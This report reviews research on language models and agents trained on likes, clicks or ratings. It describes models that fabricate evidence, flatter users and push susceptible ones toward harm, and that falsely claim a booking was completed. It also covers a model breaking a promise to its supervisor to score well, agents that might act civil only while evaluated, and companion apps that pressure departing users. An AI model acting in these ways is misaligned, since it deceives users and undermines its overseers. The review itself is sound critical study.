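Money gives authors a reason to seek engagement even if they don't care about likes. Efstratiou and colleagues, who linked agitating posts to wider reach on Twitter, warn that the payments the platform later introduced create a perverse incentive. Their data predate the payments, so they could not test this. It seems that no one has yet measured well how X's payments have changed what creators write.

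Researchers could test whether payment changes what creators post by comparing the posts of those just above and just below the payment threshold, before and after the scheme began. Studying only high earners would not be enough, because some of them were already writing provocative posts and became eligible as a result.

### What restrains people and what restrains agents

The Spanish parties that tried not to attack their opponents did so for a reason other than reach. Many people would give up some likes to avoid writing something they think is unfair or untrue. Political moderation alone doesn't seem to provide this restraint, since moderates in Brady's Twitter data responded to feedback about as much as people with extreme views. An agent's restraint comes from its training, so an operator can choose a less restrained model.

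Reputation restrains people less than one might expect. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. They suggest that people who attack a company or politician may see themselves as defending a social norm, and so have little reason to hide. An anonymous agent can neither lose reputation nor gain it by denouncing those seen as violating a norm.

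People also get tired, whereas a language agent can keep writing denunciations with the same ease. Brady and colleagues mention the idea of outrage fatigue, that outrage fades over time because feeling it is exhausting. They add that expressing outrage online may not require feeling it, and in that case fatigue would do little to limit how much outrage even people express.

Human authors and language agents differ most clearly in how much feedback they can learn from. Suppose the logarithm of likes has a standard deviation of 1.5, so that two posts by the same author often differ fourfold or more. If outraged wording raises likes by 20 percent, an author would need roughly 2,100 posts, half of them outraged, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three posts a day, that takes almost two years. An operator with 700 accounts posting at that rate would have enough posts in one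 day. A person could detect a larger increase of 67 percent in about three months. People can learn faster by copying what works for others, but then they also copy others' mistakes.

Many training methods also make the kinds of text that scored below average less likely, whereas a person may not notice that a post got fewer likes than usual. This could speed up learning toward or away from hostility, depending on how well hostile posts do.

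Agents face some limits that people don't. Developers commonly train models to refuse to write hateful or harassing posts, and a company that provides a model can cut off an operator who misuses it. Platforms can restrict automated accounts or require labels on them. Accounts that run on one model may also share phrases and posting times, so finding one can help a platform find the rest, whereas moderators have to deal separately with each person who writes similar insults.

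These limits work best against the crudest posts. In Rathje's data, the wording most strongly associated with sharing is an opponent's name or label, and a filter that blocked the word "Republicans" would make ordinary political discussion impossible. An agent could raise its engagement considerably by mentioning the other party in every post, without writing anything its developers had trained it to refuse.

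An agent may not need feedback to become more hostile. Participants in Brady's experiments favoured outrage after seeing 12 tweets, before they had received any likes. An operator who puts a community's recent posts in a model's prompt gives the model the same kind of information, and it may match the tone of those posts immediately. A developer who compares such an agent before and after engagement training could find little difference because the agent was already expressing outrage before training. The comparison should therefore include a copy of the model without the community's posts in its prompt.

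## Language models trained on audience feedback

Several research groups have trained language models on likes, clicks or ratings and compared what the models wrote before and after. These experiments resemble the training of a language agent more closely than any audit of a feed does. But most of them use other language models as the audience, and they measure false claims far more often than hostility.

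### A contest for simulated likes

The best-known experiment is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The social media task works as follows:

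1. The model receives a news article and instructions to write a post that gets the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.
2. It writes two posts about the article, with some reasoning before each.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 different readers. Each reader sees both posts, comments on them and picks one to like.
4. The researchers keep the post with more votes as a training example and discard the other.

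Two training methods use these examples. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the winning posts and the reasoning behind them. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the readers' comments, which might teach it why a post won. Each model trained on 1,024 articles and then wrote posts about 1,024 new ones.

El and Zou measured success by asking simulated readers to choose between posts by the trained and untrained versions of each model. Qwen with text feedback won 57.5 percent of these comparisons. That is 7.5 points above even, which the abstract reports as a 7.5 percent "engagement boost". It doesn't mean that the posts would get 7.5 percent more likes. A forced choice can magnify a small preference. If every reader slightly prefers one post, it wins every vote, even if people scrolling through a feed would click "like" on both posts equally often.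 Llama gained less, with win rates 2.8 points above even after rejection fine-tuning and 2.4 points above even with text feedback.

### Large percentages and small base rates

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

| Share of social media posts flagged | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
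| Qwen, disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's most quoted result, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from the top row, where flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. El and Zou report an average rise of 71 percent across both models and methods, but this averages percentage changes, and Qwen started from a very low base. If the two models' posts are pooled, the flagged share rises from 4.7 to 5.2 percent, an increase of about 11 percent. The 16.3 percent rise in unsafe encouragement, also in the abstract, amounts to about three more posts.

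Some of the abstract's other figures are paired even though they come from different models or training methods. It reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but both increases come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The sales figures, a 6.3 percent gain and 14 percent more deception, come from two differently trained versions of Llama.

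"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article, so it would flag a rounded figure but pass an invented quotation that had no number in it. In the paper's example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gives the number as 80. This is an error, but a milder one than "disinformation" suggests. When El and Zou checked 20 of these judgments by hand, they disagreed with one of the ten flagged posts and one of the ten that had passed. If a tenth of all passed posts contained an unsupported number, GPT-4o would be missing more of them than it found, but ten posts are far too few to estimate that rate.

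El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of simulated readers. This time the untrained Llama's rate was 5.86 percent instead of 7.78, and the untrained Qwen's was 2.70 percent instead of 1.66. These differences are probably noise, because neither audience had influenced the untrained models and the models' instructions don't describe the readers. Llama's apparent improvement with the first audience is only slightly larger than the difference between its two untrained rates. The standard deviations in the paper don't capture this variation, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times.

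Qwen's increase with text feedback is harder to dismiss because its rate rose to 4.79 percent with both audiences. With rejection fine-tuning, the rate fell slightly with the second audience. The safest reading is that one of the two models learned to add more unsupported numbers when it also trained on readers' comments.

### Populist speeches

El and Zou did not measure outrage or hostility in the social media posts. Their closest measure was in the election task, where they used GPT-4o to detect charged populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". These appeared in 26.7 percent of the untrained Qwen's speeches and about 30 percent of the trained versions' speeches. Llama's share rose from 23.0 percent to 24.5 or 25.0 percent, depending on the training method. With the second audience, populist language increased by 14 to 25 percent across both models and both methods.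 The increase in populist language is the most consistent finding in the paper.

In one example, the untrained model's text calls a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the text from both trained versions has the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Rathje and colleagues found similar wording, which names the other side, in widely shared posts by American politicians. But the question used with GPT-4o did not mention opponents, and a promise to "fight for the people" counted as populist even if the speech attacked nobody. El and Zou have released their simulation environments, so other researchers could rerun the social media task and score the posts for hostility at little cost.

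Training on the better of two posts is also a weaker form of selection than choosing from ten or more drafts, as in the earlier invented example. Each model went through its training examples only once, and more training might have changed the posts more.

### What simulated readers reward

The readers saw the two posts but not the article. Those who didn't know that 78 people died could penalize a false number only if it looked implausible. Real readers are often just as uninformed, but some know the subject and can post corrections that others see. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication and reduce the problem.

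They also don't report how often posts with unsupported numbers beat posts without them. That comparison would show whether the readers rewarded the numbers themselves or something that tends to come with them, such as a more detailed style.

The first audience's descriptions came from a collection of film characters that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The second audience had more ordinary descriptions, but El and Zou assigned each reader's age, sex, education, income and location at random, so the group did not match any real population. GPT-4o-mini played every reader in both audiences, so 20 votes could share one model's biases and be less independent than votes from 20 people.

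El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own writing, but their results are mixed. When they trained GPT-4o-mini to write posts for readers that it also played, it gained 1.7 points with one method and lost 1.0 with the other, as would be expected if it already wrote the way its readers liked. But it gained 8.1 and 6.4 points in the sales task, so matching the readers' style cannot explain everything. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) adds to the concern. It reports that in simulated social networks, posts by some models reliably attracted engagement and posts by others reliably failed to, and that the choice of model mattered far more than the character it was playing.

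The only test with people covered sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. Simulated customers had predicted this closely, preferring it 55.9 percent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than the reported significance level implies, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them. The test also provides little evidence about news posts, because nobody asked people whether they preferred the trained Qwen's posts, which are the source of the 188.6 percent figure.

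In one respect, simulated readers probably reward hostile or extreme content less than real readers would, because each has one vote and very active users get no extra influence.

### Fabrication in court cases

Fine-tuning might make a model less truthful regardless of what readers prefer. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that truthfulness fell by similar amounts in models fine-tuned on text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in models fine-tuned on the same amount of text from Reddit. This suggests that training on social media text generally makes models less truthful. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own posts, which may reduce truthfulness less. But they didn't train a comparison model on a randomly chosen post from each pair, so they can't separate the effect of the readers' votes from the effect of fine-tuning.

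There seems to be no direct replication of their social media task. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, and it gives better evidence that the reward itself matters. It uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. The reward is the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence it cites that the list doesn't support counts as fabricated, whether or not it contains a number.

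The smaller of the two main models was trained with 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a stubborn juror, who began at a 10 percent probability of conviction. After training, it raised that probability by 86 points on average, up from 49 before, and made more than six fabricated claims per case, up from about one. With an easier juror, who began at 50 percent, the trained model used false information in 73 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the stubborn juror. That difference is hard to explain by fine-tuning alone. Fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, in which the model tried to persuade people to view a house or improve their diet.

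Across thousands of attempts at 100 test cases, the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror included misrepresentation, false information and pressure to change one's belief. Logical argument was also associated with success. Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward is the same whichever tactic succeeds, so training favours the successful tactic that is easiest to find.

The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. As training progressed, the model's fabrications became more obvious, yet it became worse at recognizing them when asked. An operator who asks an agent whether its posts are true may therefore get less reliable answers the longer the agent trains.

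Rewarding an agent for likes differs from rewarding it for changing a juror's mind, because people can like a post because they already agree with it. An agent that writes for its supporters may therefore have less need to invent evidence than a prosecutor facing a sceptic. The difference between the two jurors fits this idea, but Wei and colleagues did not test likes.

### Comments modelled on popular ones

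In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used real likes on 2.7 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the most-liked 10 percent of the comments and another on a random selection, the kind of comparison that El and Zou's experiment lacked. They estimated that the first model's comments would get about three times as many likes as the second's (7.25 compared with 2.20).

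Nobody posted these comments, so the researchers estimated each one's likes from the real comment closest to it in meaning. Averaging the three closest comments instead lowers the ratio to just under two. The matches were also looser for the model trained on popular comments. A comment's likes depend on when it appears and how many people see it, so a similar comment on another day might get none.

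The researchers warn that such models could spread climate denial, but their estimates don't suggest that this audience rewards it. A model trained on comments denying climate change scored 1.9 likes, one trained on extreme denial scored 2.4, and one trained on comments accepting climate change scored 3.2.

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues trained programs to predict which of two real comments had more likes. The best one, based on a Portuguese language model, was right for 88 percent of random pairs when given only the comments, but for 49 percent of pairs of similar length, which is no better than chance. It had apparently learned mainly to recognize length. Other predictors held up better, but an agent trained to score well on this one would learn to write comments of the length it rated highest, and the agent's score could rise without the comments becoming more appealing or angrier.

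### Clicks from real people

Meta ran into a similar problem with AdLlama, a model it trained on clicks to suggest new wordings for advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model tended to write too much without a penalty for length.

Meta's advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers used these tests to train a program that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks per view, then used its scores as the reward for the language model. The comparison gives a cleaner signal than total likes because it accounts for how often people saw each text and holds the rest of the advertisement constant.

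For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to an older model that imitated selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their texts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions.

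Training on engagement can therefore change what real people do, even on a platform that has already tuned its advertising heavily. The study does not show whether the texts became less honest, because it reports only clicks, views, advertisements and variations, not accuracy, complaints or regretted purchases. In El and Zou's sales task, text feedback raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. If AdLlama had the same effect on every variation its advertisers created, about 1,000 more of the roughly 350,000 texts would have been misleading.

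AdLlama also had limits that a language agent might not have. It was trained in a single round on past advertisements, so it could not try new tactics and build on the ones that worked. An advertiser also had to choose each text before anyone saw it and had a reason to reject false claims about their own product, a check that is missing when an agent publishes its own posts and trains on the results.

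### Singling out susceptible users

In a private conversation, a model can treat each user differently. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and approved of replies that gave it. Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme.

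The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible and had the rest reward responsible advice. The model learned to recognize the susceptible users from details about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging harmful plans would be a poor strategy for a public post, because what pleases 2 percent of readers may put off the other 98 percent. In private conversations, the model can please both groups by treating them differently.

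Standard tests did not reveal the change. Scores for flattery and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and they matched the original model's when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. The tests did not include users like the ones the model had learned to treat differently.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In one task, the model could not complete a travel booking and had learned to tell users that it had. With the filter, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, which would be harder to notice.

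Williams and colleagues showed that a model can find people who reward harmful replies, if such people exist. They designed their simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's ratings made a model better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right. Companies train on users' ratings too, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after such ratings had helped make it excessively flattering.

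### Pursuing the score itself

An agent trained on engagement might learn a habit, such as insulting the other party, or it might learn to do whatever it believes will score well. The two are hard to tell apart as long as insults score well. If the platform starts to penalize insults, an agent with the habit will keep insulting people until further training changes it, while one that pursues the score will stop as soon as it learns of the new rule.

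*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these cases. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores its output. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

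Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, to see how their behavior changed with what they believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Training had made the model much more responsive to what it thought would score well.

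The o3 run was meant to improve the model's capabilities, not its appeal to an audience, so it does not show that training on likes would have the same effect. Højmark and colleagues expect longer training to produce more reward-seeking, partly because attending to the grader helps on many different tasks. By that reasoning, an agent trained on one platform with fixed ranking weights could do well with a simple habit. An agent trained on several platforms, or through repeated changes to the weights like those at X, would gain more from working out what is rewarded in each case.

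A reward-seeking agent would be easier to steer in some ways, since telling it that hostility is no longer rewarded could be enough to change its posts. It would also be harder to test. If it believed an evaluator was scoring it for civility, it would be civil during the evaluation and might return to insults afterwards.

Their method would suit this question. A developer could give one copy of an engagement-trained agent documents stating that a platform rewards angry arguments, give another copy documents stating that it rewards friendly ones, and compare their posts. If both copies wrote equally hostile posts, the hostility would be a habit that didn't depend on what the agent had been told the platform rewards.

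### Feedback from divided audiences

People on the left and right may come to use different AI models, and each model may then learn mostly from one side's feedback. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether this would make the models diverge. They took pairs of identical models and fine-tuned one on preferences from a simulated audience that was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and the other on preferences from an audience with the reverse split. They then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the two parties disagree.

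| Model | Questions answered differently by the pair |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of this divergence is probably random, and the study can't show how much because it has no pairs trained separately on the same audience's feedback. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For Qwen, the difference extended to whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training.

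The simulated audiences exaggerate real divisions in two ways. A simulated Democrat always prefers the answer most popular among Democrats, so an answer that 55 percent of the party supports can win the approval of every simulated member. The 90 to 10 split is also much sharper than any the researchers found among real users. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, party affiliation changed how often people chose a given model by about 10 percentage points, or 20 when they could earn money for accurate answers. With two models and equally large parties, a 20-point difference produces audiences split 60 to 40.

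Törnberg and colleagues simulated users choosing among language models while the models adapted to their users. Small political differences between the models could grow, but only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The models' initial order from left to right hardly changed, so small differences at the start largely determined where each model ended up.

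These results don't measure hostility, since a model can move toward one party's positions on taxes or immigration without insulting the other party. They are more relevant to an agent that posts in a partisan community and learns only from that community's reactions. Such an agent could adopt the community's opinions even on subjects it has rarely posted about, as Qwen did.

In a small test with one run per condition, combining feedback from both sides nearly eliminated the divergence between two models. They gave different answers to 31.9 percent of questions when each learned from its own audience, and to 3.8 percent when both learned from the general population. An operator with accounts in several communities could also combine their feedback, but would have to count each person once instead of counting every like, to keep the most active partisans from dominating.

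## AI-written posts and chatbots in everyday use

Language models simulated most of the readers in the laboratory experiments, but people already react to large amounts of AI-assisted writing every day. Most of this writing probably comes from people who ask a general-purpose chatbot for a draft, not from agents trained on engagement. Readers' reactions to it can still suggest what an agent trained on them would learn.

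### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 people from June 2025 to February 2026. The researchers scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, a program that estimates how heavily AI has written or edited a text. One of them, Steve Rathje, also led the earlier study of words about political opponents.

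Some people get more reactions than others whatever they write, so the main analysis compares posts by the same author. It covers 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts got 1.5 percent more engagement (reactions and comments). Over the whole scale, that comes to about 16 percent.

Ten features of the posts, grouped in the table, accounted for 92.4 percent of this association. A negative share means the feature worked against AI-assisted posts.

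| Feature | Difference in a post scoring 0.1 higher | Share of the association |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 59.9% |
| Links | 11.9% less likely to have one | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | More requests to comment, share or follow, fewer closing questions | 4.8% |
| Formatting | More bullet points and emoji, fewer hashtags | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | Less positive by 0.004 SD | −3.1% |

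The figure for requests overstates the role of engagement bait. Nearly half of it comes from closing questions such as "Agree?", which were less common in AI-assisted posts and were linked to slightly less engagement. Explicit requests to comment, share or follow explain only about 2.5 percent of the association.

Requests for comments could matter much more for an agent trained to maximize comments. Posts that asked for comments got about 60 percent more of them than the same author's other posts, but only 3.1 percent of posts asked. AI-assisted posts therefore left most of this gain unused, and training would strongly favor using it. Many platforms try to demote posts that make these requests, which would reduce the gain where they succeed.

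Wu and colleagues also found that politics was the subject of 1.6 percent of posts by the fifth of authors who used the most AI, and 5.9 percent of posts by the fifth who used the least. AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive than others, but readers didn't reward that. A fully positive post got about 35 percent more engagement than a neutral one by the same author. AI-assisted posts therefore don't seem to have gained engagement by being angrier. An agent trained on these reactions might start by writing long, cheerful posts without links.

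That forecast may not hold elsewhere. People on LinkedIn write in front of employers and clients, who may punish a tirade that would do well on X. The study also didn't measure anger or hostility toward opponents, and its data don't separate types of reaction or include shares. The political difference is between groups of people, so it may only reflect that people who write about politics use AI less.

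The detector is another weak point. Wu and colleagues ran it on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT existed, and it put 6.56 percent of them in its highest AI class. The average score was 0.390 for these old posts and 0.504 for the new ones, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that AI wrote 40 percent of a post. If the detector tends to give higher scores to long human-written posts without links, some of the association could appear without any use of AI. Repeating the engagement analysis on the old posts would test this.

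Even with a perfect detector, the data would not show that AI caused the extra engagement. Someone with important news may spend longer on the post and ask a chatbot to polish it, but get more reactions because of the news itself. The sample also seems to favour successful posts. The researchers collected posts that their participants had written, commented on or reacted to, and only 1.2 percent of the posts had no reactions or comments.

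Tracking the same people over time adds only a little evidence. Among people with at least four posts, those whose average AI score rose by 0.1 or more got 5.6 percent more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history than in the first, compared with 1.9 percent more for those whose scores barely changed. When the researchers included everyone with at least two posts, the difference between the groups fell to 0.9 percent and was not significant.

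People whose scores rose posted 10.7 percent more often, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7 percent less often. This fits the idea that AI increases the supply of posts, although people whose scores fell also posted 4.5 percent more often. The people who increased their use of AI did not ask for engagement more often than before.

### A social network of language models

On Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, every user is a language model. Each agent usually starts with a short description of its character, keeps a memory of what it has done, and chooses whether to post, reply, like or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

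About 31 percent of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, and humans were a common subject. On average, these agents drew 0.20 SD more engagement than the others. But 80 percent of them did slightly better with their non-toxic posts, while the other 20 percent did far better with their toxic ones.

The higher average may come from how much an agent posts. If each post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, an agent with 100 posts has about a 10 percent chance of having written a toxic one, and an agent with 1,000 posts has about a 63 percent chance. If prolific agents also have more followers, the "toxic" group will get more engagement even if no reader cares about toxicity.

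Comparing posts by the same agent avoids that problem, but the 80 to 20 split could also be a statistical artifact, because a few very popular posts pull an author's average above what a typical post gets. If the logarithm of engagement has a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example about human authors, 77 percent of posts fall below their author's average. So even if toxicity had no effect, an agent with a single toxic post would usually seem to do worse with toxicity, and occasionally much better.

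The agents acted on prompts and memories and were not trained on engagement. Even so, their posts became less like their original descriptions, and agents that followed each other grew more alike over a year, which resembles the norm learning that Brady and colleagues found in people. When Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents whether they would repeat one of their old toxic posts, those told to consider the harm first were 43 percent less willing. The researchers did not test whether this instruction changed what the agents later posted.

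### Labels that disclose AI

Readers are poor at recognizing AI writing, so its success on LinkedIn may depend on authors not disclosing it. Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully studied disclosure on TikTok using 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, from the newsletter Science Says. Posts that disclosed AI got about 7 to 8 percent fewer likes than comparable posts, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, from the public relations agency Sherlock Communications.

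Surveys tend to find weaker effects on engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels that only identified a post as AI-generated hardly changed people's intention to engage with it. Labels that warned of misleading content were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a British experiment in which labels made text about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it. Intentions stated in a survey are a poor substitute for likes on a real platform, so the TikTok result is more relevant to what an agent would learn.

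An agent would learn from a 7 percent loss to avoid disclosure if it had the choice. It would often succeed, because platforms fail to label a lot of AI content. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, even though 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of their origin. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, and X labelled 7 of 17.

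Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes that the researchers identified in a separate sample of posts, found mostly by searching for sensitive subjects such as war and elections. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Text is even harder to label automatically, because words copied from a chatbot have no file metadata.

Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. If readers treat the lack of a label as a sign of honesty, an agent whose posts go unlabelled gains credibility as well as likes.

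### AI content in people's feeds

Pangram, a company that sells AI detection and helped develop EditLens, measured how much AI writing people saw while browsing in 2026. Users of its browser extension agreed to share results for about a million posts over two months. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, AI wrote about 41 percent of the LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. On X, it wrote a quarter of long-form articles and helped with another 23 percent. The share was about one in ten for longer posts on Reddit and Substack.

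In the same data, however, people wrote 98 percent of the Reddit replies, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Agents that argue in replies may therefore still be much rarer than AI-written posts. But short replies are harder to classify, and the extension scanned only texts of at least 50 words.

Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one in 10,000 human texts as AI-written. That is far below the error rate Wu and colleagues found for EditLens, an open model that may perform differently from the company's own product. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, thinks typical users see even more AI content than people who install a detector, because detector users are more likely to block accounts that post it.

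The figures for video are rougher. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59 percent) as slop, although a heading in its *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives the figure as one in three. A similar Kapwing test found about 21 percent on YouTube Shorts, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. A test with one new account doesn't measure what a platform recommends once it has data on a user's tastes.

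The fact-checking organization Science Feedback examined only misleading posts in Europe and found that 24 percent of those on TikTok contained AI-generated images or video, compared with 4.4 percent on X (*What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*).

These figures are all shares of what people or researchers saw. Without a chronological baseline, they can't show whether ranking amplified AI content. In May 2026 LinkedIn said it would discourage AI content, and it has removed its AI writing assistant from the button for new posts. Wu and colleagues' data end three months before the announcement, so the gains they found may have shrunk since.

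### The GPT-4o update

In a private conversation with a chatbot, only the user can approve of a reply. OpenAI uses this approval in reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought that training on user ratings, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

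Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. The automated tests looked good, and most of the signals from a small trial with real users were positive. The company trusted those results over the testers' doubts. But a trial that measures whether users like a model is badly suited to detecting whether the model tries too hard to please them.

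By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

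### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. Many earn money from advertisements or subscriptions, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an AI companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times with each of six apps. Two of the researchers then judged whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon.

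| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives 37 percent for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the average falls to 31 percent once Flourish, a wellness app, is counted. The abstract also calls the goodbyes "real", although the researchers wrote them.

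De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column covers only people who sent at least one more message, about 50 for each manipulative reply.

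| Companion's reply | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4% |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 33% |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 11% |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6% |
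| Begged the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 21% |

The most effective manipulative reply made people stay six times as long, an increase of only 82 seconds. Curiosity explained much of its success. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. Of the people who kept writing, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. One of them replied "You can't stop me", which a system that counts messages would record as engagement.

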